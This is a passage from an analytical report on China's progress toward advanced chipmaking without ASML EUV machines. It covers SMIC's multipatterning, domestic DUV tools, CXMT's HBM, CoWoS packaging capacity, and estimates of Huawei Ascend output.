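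Chinese firms would also have to develop several inputs at once. They have barely started developing photoresists for EUV, and they supply less than 1% of the photoresist for two older kinds of DUV lithography. A chipmaker using a Chinese EUV machine with Japanese photoresist would still be exposed to export controls.

Knowing ASML's design saves time mostly at the beginning, and China is already past much of that stage. AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML needed another 12 to 14 years to reach volume production of 5 nm chips, and it spent much of that time increasing the power and reliability of a design that already worked. China could shorten this stage by paying for many test machines at once, but only if its suppliers can make enough good mirrors for them. A first working chip could plausibly come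 around 2030, but ASML's monopoly looks safer for production at scale.

The unaided centrifuge programmes Kemp studied took small teams about two years on average. China's EUV project has had far more people, including former ASML engineers, as well as parts from ASML machines, but after six years it had generated EUV light without producing any chips. A crude EUV machine would also be less useful than a crude centrifuge, because its owner would be competing with firms that buy from ASML. ASML expects its high-numerical-aperture machines to start supporting volume production in 2027, a year before the Chinese government's target for a first working chip.

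## How SMIC and Huawei make advanced chips without EUV

No fab in China has an ASML EUV machine, but Chinese phones and AI servers already contain advanced Chinese chips. Huawei designs the best-known of these. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, prints the chips with immersion DUV lithography, in which the light passes through a layer of water. SMIC gets finer patterns than one exposure allows by using multipatterning, which builds up a single layer of the chip in several passes.

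### Counting the exposures

Pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, measures how tightly a chip layer packs its wires. A single immersion exposure can print wires at a pitch of about 80 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured a pitch of 32.5 nm in the finest wires of N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, cut open a Kirin 9030, the processor in one of Huawei's phones, in its laboratory.

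One way to make such wires would be to divide them among three masks, with the wires on each mask 97.5 nm apart, and print the masks one after another. Alignment is the problem with this method, because the gaps between the finished wires are only about 10 nm wide. ASML's current flagship immersion machines align one exposure with another to about 2.5 nm, and an error of that size would use up a quarter of the gap.

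SMIC seems to have used self-aligned quadruple patterning instead. The machine prints guide lines 130 nm apart. The fab coats them with a thin film, etches it away everywhere except on the sides of each guide, and then removes the guides. This leaves two lines for each guide, spaced 65 nm apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 32.5 nm. The spacing depends on the thickness of the film, which fabs can control very precisely. Ahmad and Wagner inferred the method from the spacing of the wires and from small differences in width between neighbouring wires.

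This leaves long, unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that stop in particular places, so the fab has to cut the lines with further exposures. Cuts in neighbouring wires may be only 32.5 nm apart, while one exposure needs about 80 nm between them. To be able to cut any wire, the fab would need three cutting masks. Including the exposure for the guide lines, the total would be four exposures, whereas an EUV machine could print the wires and their ends in one. SMIC's actual number may be lower, because designers can restrict where wires end, though that makes the circuit harder to pack.

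The newest immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour, but this layer needs four exposures, so they finish it on about 82 wafers an hour. ASML's standard EUV machine handles 220, so SMIC would need nearly three immersion machines to replace one EUV machine. The machine time still costs slightly less. If an immersion machine costs about $80 million, lasts five years and runs 80% of the time, each exposure costs about $7. Four cost $28, compared with $32 for one exposure on the EUV machine. Most of the penalty for using four exposures comes from the other steps, because each exposure needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, and the wafer spends longer in the fab.

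Every extra step can also ruin chips. Suppose each exposure and its related steps together spoil 1% of them. After ten fine layers, 90% of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, and 67% survive with four. If the loss is 2% each time, 82% and 45% survive, so multipatterning lowers yield more at a fab with poor control of each step. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* adds that edge-placement errors get worse the further a fab pushes the technique.

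### From 7 nm towards 5 nm

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, so SMIC knew it could be done. By 2022 SMIC was shipping chips from N+1, its first 7 nm-class process, under co-chief executive Liang Mong-song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung. The next version, N+2, followed in 2023 with Huawei's Kirin 9000S chip. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process.

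This was a step backwards for Huawei, because TSMC had made a phone processor for it on a 5 nm process in 2020, before Huawei lost access to TSMC late that year. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that SMIC's N+3 process, used for Huawei's Kirin 9030, was still well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. Some observers had thought SMIC had reached 5 nm when the Kirin 9030 appeared in 2025.

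Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3, SMIC's best process in 2025, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV, but about 18% less than the roughly 138 million of the TSMC 5 nm process that Huawei used in 2020.

N+3's density makes it look somewhat better than it is, because SMIC achieved that density partly through design choices that have drawbacks. For example, each transistor has only two fins, the thin ridges that carry its current, which saves space but reduces how much current it can carry. At similar power, the fast core in Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip from 2020, is 57% faster than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030, which draws about 4.5 watts. Some of that difference is due to Apple's better core design, so the lack of EUV doesn't explain all of it.

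SMIC can probably make denser chips without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but only with quadruple patterning on more layers, and they expect this step to be harder than the last one. After that, SMIC could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimeter by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. These are estimates of what the technique allows, and SMIC has not announced either process.

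### ASML's older machines

SMIC's advanced production depends on immersion machines from ASML. In 2020, the US government put SMIC on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence. But the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the licensing policy was permissive and that SMIC kept receiving equipment. The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's newer immersion models in September 2023.

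Chinese companies bought heavily even after that. The rules bar only the most advanced immersion machines from the whole country and restrict older ones for particular companies. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025), which summarises a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report, says that about 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. ASML shipped 129 that year, so China would have received about 90. These machines also print many kinds of ordinary chips, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the machines are used for 7 nm.

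Knowledge moves between fabs, which also weakens rules that name particular companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to its rival Hua Hong because the Chinese government told it to. The House committee wants country-wide bans that would also cover older immersion machines.

Servicing may give Western governments more leverage than new sales do. According to the CNAS report, ASML typically needs to service its machines about every six months, and without this China's fleet would deteriorate sharply within a year. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales and servicing of immersion machines for five Chinese chipmakers. It had not become law when James wrote about it in August. Chinese fabs have been preparing by hiring outside engineers and buying grey-market parts, so a ban might do less damage than CNAS expects.

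### The Chinese immersion machines

China has also started to build its own immersion machines. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters, July 2026) cites one unnamed person who identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, has absorbed teams from two lithography firms, state-backed SMEE and the Huawei-linked start-up Yuliangsheng. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as a central organiser of the wider effort, backing suppliers and introducing them to chipmakers.

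Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to the news site The Information. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. Even if Aishengna meets both targets, its two-year output will be less than a third of what ASML appears to have sold to China in 2024 alone. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines by 2025, so the programme is only about a year late.

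The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. SMIC has been testing an earlier version from Yuliangsheng since September 2025, which the Financial Times compared to a model ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited this year's production. Japan could restrict those parts in a future round of controls.

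Reuters' source said the machines needed further testing. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five, earlier than Reuters had suggested. No results from these trials have come out since, including figures for speed, alignment or yield. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that a handful of machines is little evidence of how high-volume production would go, since that depends on all three over thousands of wafers.

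For now the machines are mainly a backup in case ASML's become unavailable. They have a guaranteed market, though, because since the end of 2025 Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment domestically.

### Using more silicon

Chip designers can also work around a weak process, for example by splitting a large processor into chiplets, small chips that a packaging plant joins together. This helps most when yields are poor. Suppose a wafer has one fatal defect for every 5 cm², scattered at random. A 6 cm² chip then has a 30% chance (e^(−6/5)) of having no defects, while a 3 cm² chip has a 55% chance. The maker can test the small chips first and join only good ones, so a working processor uses about 11 cm² of silicon instead of 20 cm². Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI accelerator, combines two processor chips in one package. Chiplets make up for bad yields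 but don't give Huawei an advantage, because Nvidia also combines two chips in its own accelerators.

Huawei also plans to stack logic chips face to face, a method it calls LogicFolding. Signals then travel shorter distances, which should make the chip faster. Deng reported in July 2026 that Huawei's next phone processor would use LogicFolding (*Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*). Huawei expects to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, but that figure counts transistors in every layer of the stack. Counting the same way, Ahmad and Wagner got 460 million for an AMD accelerator due in 2026.

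A company could avoid the hardest multipatterning by using more chips from an older node. By TSMC's figures, its 7 nm process fit about 3.3 times as much logic into a given area as its 16 nm process and could cut power by about 65%. Doing the same work at 16 nm would therefore take more than three times the silicon and nearly three times the electricity. That might be acceptable for a modest system, but it would make a cluster for training frontier models enormous.

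Linking many weaker processors has worked better, because AI developers can divide a model's calculations among them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, released in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C processors with thousands of optical links. Nvidia's competing GB200 NVL72 has 72 processors. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's system could do about 300 million billion calculations a second, compared with 180 million billion for Nvidia's, but drew 559 kilowatts to Nvidia's 145. By these estimates, each Ascend processor did less than a third of the work of an Nvidia one, and each calculation took 2.3 times as much energy. Press reports put the price of Huawei's system at about $8 million and the NVL72's at roughly $3 million, so the same computing power costs about 60% more from Huawei.

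These figures are an imperfect measure of the disadvantage Huawei faces from using SMIC's process, because TSMC probably made many of the Ascend chips in the early systems before it learned who they were for. But TSMC's chips were also 7 nm, so the comparison still shows roughly how much of a disadvantage it is to use that generation.

The extra electricity is a smaller problem than the extra chips. Enough NVL72s to match one CloudMatrix would draw about 242 kilowatts, 317 fewer than the CloudMatrix does. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs around $220,000 a year, less than 3% of the system's price. China is also adding generating capacity at roughly ten times the American pace, according to the CNAS report. Chips are harder to obtain. A system with more than five times as many processors needs more than five times as many working chips, and the fab must also make up for any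 lost to poor yields.

### Why waste mattered less to Iraq

China's choice of multipatterning resembles Iraq's choice in 1981 of the calutron, a wasteful way to enrich uranium. Like the calutron, multipatterning was well known and relied on equipment that export controls still allowed, and it consumed resources China could supply, mainly money and electricity.

But a bomb needs a fixed amount of material, and the explosion is the same however efficiently the plant made it. Although Iraq's calutrons were slow, other countries' progress didn't make Iraq's target harder to reach.

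Huawei is competing with Nvidia chips that improve every year. If Nvidia's chips did 40% more computation with the same electricity each year while Huawei's stood still, a 2.3-fold efficiency gap would grow to more than sixfold in three years. Huawei's chips have improved too, but much of that progress goes into keeping the gap from widening, and each further step with DUV is harder than the one before.

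Some uses of AI chips are more like the bomb in this respect. Running a trained model takes a certain amount of computing, which better algorithms tend to reduce. Ahmad and Wagner argue that Chinese chips could matter strategically without matching TSMC's if they are good enough for phones, running models, and work where security rules out foreign hardware. The Chinese government can also steer customers to Huawei who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Inefficiency does the most harm in training frontier models, because a developer with too few good processors falls behind competitors who can buy better ones.

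## High-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging

Besides processors from SMIC, Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to make AI accelerators. Both have been in short supply worldwide, HBM because very few firms can make it and packaging mostly because demand grew faster than companies built factories.

### Why memory limits an AI processor

To write each word or word fragment, a language model's processor has to fetch billions of weights from memory. An accelerator with eight stacks of HBM3E, the generation that currently earns the most revenue, can read about 9.6 terabytes a second, or 1.2 terabytes per stack. If a model uses 100 billion one-byte weights, reading them takes about 10 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 96 fragments a second, however fast the processor calculates. The accelerator can serve many users with each read, but it then has to store data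 for all their conversations and may run out of memory space.

HBM is fast because it moves data over many connections at once. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) reports that HBM3E has 1,024 data connections, each carrying at least 9.2 billion bits a second, which works out to about 1,180 gigabytes a second. An ordinary DDR5 module with 64 connections, each carrying 6.4 billion bits a second, delivers about 51 gigabytes a second.

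### How memory makers build a stack

HBM starts as wafers of DRAM, the type of chip that computers use as working memory. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each chip and fills them with copper to make vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the silicon is a few tens of micrometres thick and the copper is exposed on both sides.

Next, a machine stacks eight or twelve of these chips, with tiny solder bumps joining each one to its neighbour. SK Hynix melts all the joints in a stack at once and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound. Samsung and Micron press the chips together with a thin film between them. A base chip at the bottom manages the traffic between the memory and the processor. SK Hynix, the leading memory maker, now relies on TSMC to make the base chip for HBM4, the next generation.

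Thin chips warp and crack, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If the manufacturer adds each layer successfully 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks and 78% of twelve-layer stacks work. At 95% per layer, the figures are 66% and 54%. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis study, that even the leading suppliers have trouble with cracking, heat and yield loss in twelve-layer HBM4. They expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra accelerator to use twelve layers instead of sixteen, partly because sixteen-layer stacks would waste more memory during a shortage.

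### Three suppliers and the 2024 export ban

SK Hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are already producing HBM4. Samsung began sending customers samples of HBM4E, the next version, in May, and SK Hynix followed in June, The Investor reports. Both companies quote speeds of up to 16 billion bits a second per connection for HBM4E. Stacks in the HBM4 family have 2,048 connections, so one HBM4E stack could deliver about 4.1 terabytes a second, more than three times as much as HBM3E.

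Experience with ordinary memory does not guarantee success with HBM. Samsung is the largest DRAM maker, but its twelve-layer HBM3E reportedly did not get Nvidia's approval until September 2025, about a year and a half after Samsung announced it.

The United States added HBM to its export controls on China in December 2024, calling it critical to training and running AI at scale. The rule sets its limit by bandwidth per square millimetre and also covers memory made in South Korea with American technology. According to Wang and colleagues, the three suppliers may not sell China HBM2E, a generation from around 2020, or anything better.

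The ban on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately to Chinese customers was still in force in 2026. But Washington's decision to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, which comes with six stacks of HBM3E, gave those customers a legal way to get this memory as part of the chip.

Chinese firms also obtain HBM illegally or through loopholes. Wang and colleagues describe sales through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that do not count as finished processors, and Chinese firms then remove the memory and package it with their own chips. Reuters' sources say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that such leaks do not defeat them because smuggled hardware arrives in small, irregular batches.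 That seems right for a company that wants to build large, uniform clusters, but irregular supply matters less to one that only needs to keep a modest production line going.

SemiWiki (2026) reports that Huawei has relied on Samsung HBM that it stockpiled before the ban. The stockpile has helped Huawei much as imported low-enriched uranium would have helped Iraq, because a foreign supplier had already done most of the difficult work. But every accelerator Huawei builds uses up some of the stockpile. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers had raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. SemiWiki considers HBM a bigger limit on Huawei's output than processors.

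### CXMT's first HBM3E

China's main hope for replacing this memory is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, to Huawei and its partners and planned large-scale production in 2026. People in the industry later said the memory was still in testing and mass production within the year looked unlikely, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 because its customers would want something more competitive in 2027.

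CXMT started making small quantities of HBM3E in August. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, have been testing it with their processors. Reuters reported on 28 October that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, even though only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

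In their model of CXMT's earlier eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that about 35% of the DRAM chips pass their tests and about 70% of the stacks made from good chips work, for an overall yield of roughly 25%. If stacking errors cause all the stack failures, CXMT adds each layer successfully about 96% of the time. At the same rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

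In Wang and colleagues' model, CXMT loses far more chips before stacking than during it, although they call stacking the major obstacle. A failed stack wastes eight good chips, whereas CXMT can discard a bad chip before spending money on stacking. Even so, raising the DRAM yield to 85%, about the industry standard for an established process of this generation, would more than double output, while perfect stacking would raise it by only 43%.

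US limits on wafer-processing equipment therefore matter, because they make it harder for CXMT to improve the DRAM itself. The lack of EUV machines hasn't stopped CXMT yet. Micron made the next generation of DRAM without EUV, and Wang and colleagues think CXMT could in theory do the same, though with more difficulty. CXMT's stacking partners face fewer restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports that three Chinese equipment makers, Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are developing machines to assemble HBM.

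CXMT has also had good commercial reasons to favor ordinary DRAM, which currently earns higher margins than HBM and gives more than three times as many bits per wafer. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expect this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they think the Chinese government will push for it. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed its shares in July, but its prospectus does not mention HBM.

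CXMT would get as many working stacks from those 55,000 wafers, if its yield stayed at 25%, as SK Hynix would get from about 20,000 at a yield of 70%, assuming the same number of chips on each wafer.

People familiar with CXMT put its lag in HBM at three to five years, according to The Investor, and CEIAS puts it at three to four. The two years between SK Hynix's start of HBM3E mass production in 2024 and CXMT's first small batches understate CXMT's lag in mass production. CXMT has money, a guaranteed home market and engineers with foreign experience, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. Its competitors are investing too. SEMI (2026), an industry association, expects spending on memory equipment to pass $50 billion in 2026, with HBM as one of the main reasons.

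### How CoWoS joins processor and memory

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order in which TSMC assembles the package.

TSMC first makes the silicon base, called the interposer. Eight HBM3E stacks need 8,192 data connections to the processor, and the boards under ordinary chips cannot hold wires fine enough for that. The interposer's wires are much coarser than those inside a processor, so a fab can print them with much older lithography machines.

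Machines then place the processor and the memory stacks side by side on the interposer while it is still part of a wafer, and attach them with tiny solder bumps. Resin fills the gaps and holds everything in place. TSMC grinds the back of the wafer to expose the copper vias that run through the interposer, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer into modules. Finally, TSMC or a contractor mounts each module on a substrate, a small board whose wiring spreads the connections out far enough to attach the package to a server's circuit board.

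Large packages are harder to make because a lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once, and the interposer for an AI accelerator may be several times that size. TSMC's newer version, CoWoS-L, uses small silicon bridges where chips need dense wiring and cheaper material elsewhere. DIGITIMES forecast in 2025 that CoWoS-L would account for 75% of TSMC's CoWoS by the end of 2026.

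TSMC plans packages as large as 14 full exposures, or about 12,000 square millimetres. Even with no wasted area, a standard wafer would hold fewer than six of them. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, the company is aiming for packages with 24 HBM stacks in 2029. Larger packages can therefore increase demand for packaging wafers even if customers buy the same number of accelerators.

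### TSMC's capacity and its rivals

TSMC does not regularly publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from suppliers and analysts. The table combines Nenni's estimates in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* with more recent ones from equipment makers, reported in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
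| 2024 | 30,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | about 70,000 |
| End of 2026 | over 130,000 |
| 2027 (target) | about 200,000 or more |

In 2024, TSMC planned to have a little over four times its 2023 CoWoS capacity by 2026, according to AnandTech. It now looks set to have eight to ten times its 2023 capacity. Some in the industry expect 240,000 to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, although AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028.

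Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). CoWoS was still short in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), and by October TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price rise (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

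Customers are therefore looking for alternatives to CoWoS. Intel's method, EMIB, uses a small silicon bridge inside the substrate instead of a full-size interposer. TrendForce thinks this could cost less than CoWoS if yields are similar. Intel is preparing a newer version, EMIB-T, for high-volume production to supply customers in 2027, but its performance and reliability at that scale are unproven. Samsung has its own interposer method, I-Cube, and can also make both the processor and the HBM.

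Contract packagers, which assemble chips made by other companies, offer further alternatives. In 2024, DIGITIMES forecast that the two largest, ASE and Amkor, would together have capacity for 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, compared with more than 65,000 at TSMC. In 2025, it forecast that packaging similar to CoWoS would make up 28% of combined world capacity in 2026. TrendForce reports that Powertech, a smaller Taiwanese packager, planned to double its investment in 2026 to a record NT$40 billion and has a method meant to compete with CoWoS-L.

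China has sought to master high-density packaging since at least 2015, when its Made in China 2025 industrial plan called for it. Tongfu Microelectronics, one of China's leading packaging firms, works closely with CXMT. The lithography firm SMEE delivered its first machine for this kind of packaging in 2022 and showed new models in November 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE says more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines are Chinese, but that claim doesn't cover its packaging machines. Packaging machines are much easier for SMEE to build because the patterns are far coarser.

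### Is packaging difficult or just scarce?

The best evidence that investment has limited the supply of packaging is the speed of TSMC's expansion. An increase in output of at least eightfold in three years would be impossible if the work depended on skills that take a decade to learn. Wei told investors that developing a new generation of processors and bringing it to volume production now takes five to seven years, while packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*).

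Wei even welcomed competition from Intel. A chief executive has reason to sound relaxed about a rival, but TSMC does earn most of its money from making wafers, and it can sell more of them if another company has room to package them. Wei also called wafer production and packaging "two different things", since otherwise ASE would already be competing with TSMC in both. Packaging has also been somewhat less profitable for TSMC than its business as a whole (TrendForce, 2024), so the company had less reason to build packaging capacity far ahead of demand.

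CoWoS capacity has been in short supply since 2023, according to SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026). If the technology were easy to copy, three years of unmet demand should have produced a large rival by now. Wccftech attributes the shortage to competitors' failure to reproduce the technology well enough. The shortage has also spread to packaging equipment, substrates and raw materials, which a new competitor would need too.

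Quality is part of the explanation. TSMC's CoWoS yield is above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). If the processor and memory in one package cost $10,000 and a failure destroys them all, failures add about $200 to the cost of each good package at a 98% yield and about $1,100 at a 90% yield. A packager with lower prices but lower yields could easily cost its customer more overall, and its failures would also waste HBM that the customer might struggle to replace.

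This makes it hard for customers to leave TSMC, but its rivals already sell similar packaging, and a customer that cannot get CoWoS may accept a lower yield. If all three HBM suppliers refuse a buyer, it has to rely on smuggled memory, old stock or CXMT. HBM is therefore a stronger chokepoint than CoWoS. However, CXMT started developing HBM perhaps as early as 2024 and shipped HBM3E samples in 2026, which suggests that the HBM chokepoint will weaken.

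A ban on packaging services would probably delay Chinese firms less than the ban on HBM has. China already has its own packaging companies, and its government can pay for the failed packages if it wants accelerators badly enough. It is less certain how well those companies would perform at TSMC's scale, because China has not had enough HBM for them to try.

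## Huawei's Ascend output as a breakout calculation for chips

Analysts estimate Huawei's output of Ascend accelerators much as they estimate Iran's breakout time, using stocks of parts and suppliers' capacity in place of uranium and centrifuges. They express the result in chips per year instead of days.

### The smallest of three limits

An accelerator needs working processor dies, stacks of HBM and a packaging line to join them. Yearly output cannot exceed the smallest of these three limits:

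- processors: W × D × Y ÷ n
- memory: S ÷ s
- packaging: P

The fab processes W wafers a year, with D dies on each wafer and a yield of Y. Each accelerator contains n dies and s HBM stacks. The year's supply of HBM stacks is S, and the packaging lines can assemble P accelerators.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, has two dies and eight stacks. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports the bank's forecast that SMIC would process 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, with 78 dies on each and a yield of 30%. A full year at that rate gives a processor limit of

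7,000 × 12 × 78 × 0.30 ÷ 2 ≈ 983,000 accelerators

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per accelerator, that would limit production to about 250,000 accelerators without foreign memory.

Figures for China's packaging capacity are hard to find. Liao argues in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* that packaging increasingly determines how fast AI chips reach customers. But if one packaging wafer holds 20 accelerators, making 250,000 accelerators a year takes only about 1,000 wafers a month, less than 2% of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025. Failed packages may matter more than capacity. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, in which case only 200,000 of the 250,000 accelerators would be usable.

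Memory is the lowest limit by a wide margin, so SMIC's yield hardly matters until Huawei gets more HBM. The table leaves out packaging losses. It compares CXMT's 2 million stacks with a supply of 15 million, roughly what Huawei would have if it could also use all the foreign HBM that China stockpiled.

| SMIC's yield | Processor limit | Output with 2 million stacks | Output with 15 million stacks |
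|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 655,000 | 250,000 | 655,000 |
| 30% | 983,000 | 250,000 | 983,000 |
| 40% | 1.31 million | 250,000 | 1.31 million |
| 70% | 2.29 million | 250,000 | 1.88 million |

With only Chinese memory, processors would limit output only if the yield fell below 8%. All four yields in the table come from published estimates. The lowest is from industry sources who spoke to CSIS, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The Financial Times reported nearly 40% for the 910C in early 2025, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Morgan Stanley expected 70% by 2027.

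Estimates of Ascend output that count only processors can be very high. Wccftech used a reported SMIC target of 50,000 wafers a month and the 20% yield to estimate output of 400,000 910Cs a month, or nearly 5 million a year. That many would require about 38 million HBM stacks.

It is also easy to get the timing wrong. Wang and colleagues expect a sixfold increase in HBM wafers at CXMT, spread over 2026. Epoch AI allows for this gradual increase and for the five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of the unadjusted figure.

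### Is memory really the limit?

Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its HBM controls during trade talks, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is good evidence that HBM is the more pressing shortage, because the Chinese government presumably knows what its companies lack.

McGuire suspects in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that SMIC is also a serious constraint. Huawei's 2026 accelerators, the Ascend 950 series, are less powerful than the 910C, and McGuire thinks this could mean that SMIC made few or none of the 910C's dies. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity so that Huawei's orders came first. CEIAS concludes that China cannot make enough of either processors or memory. These accounts are compatible if Huawei has enough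 processors because other Chinese chip designers go without.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary too. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's figure of fewer than 20,000 for the whole country, apparently also per month. Nikkei's figure is for output rather than capacity, which may explain part of the gap. Either estimate would be enough for the 7,000 wafers in the example.

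Huawei has changed its designs to get around both shortages. Epoch AI estimates that each 950 die measures about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for each 910C die. If defects are scattered at random and 30% of the larger dies work, about 48% of the smaller ones should work. Around 140 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 68 working dies per wafer instead of 23.

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions to save HBM. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR probably uses slower memory of the kind found in phones. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic than generating answers. Two people with knowledge of the plans said Huawei would ship about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026 (RTHK, 2026). Patel and colleagues had dismissed this slower memory as unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale, so the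 950PR is only a partial solution.

### Why estimates of Ascend output differ

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend output in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 accelerators. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, gave Congress the lowest figure in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Press reports of Huawei's plans rely on unnamed sources. For 2026, the House committee quotes a Bloomberg report that White House officials had seen estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs.

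| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 | – |
| Huawei's plans, as reported | 400,000 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 without foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| White House, as reported | – | "a few million" |

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up dies and accelerators. The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies each, the 910Cs alone would use 1.2 million of those dies, so the total would yield fewer than 1.6 million accelerators.

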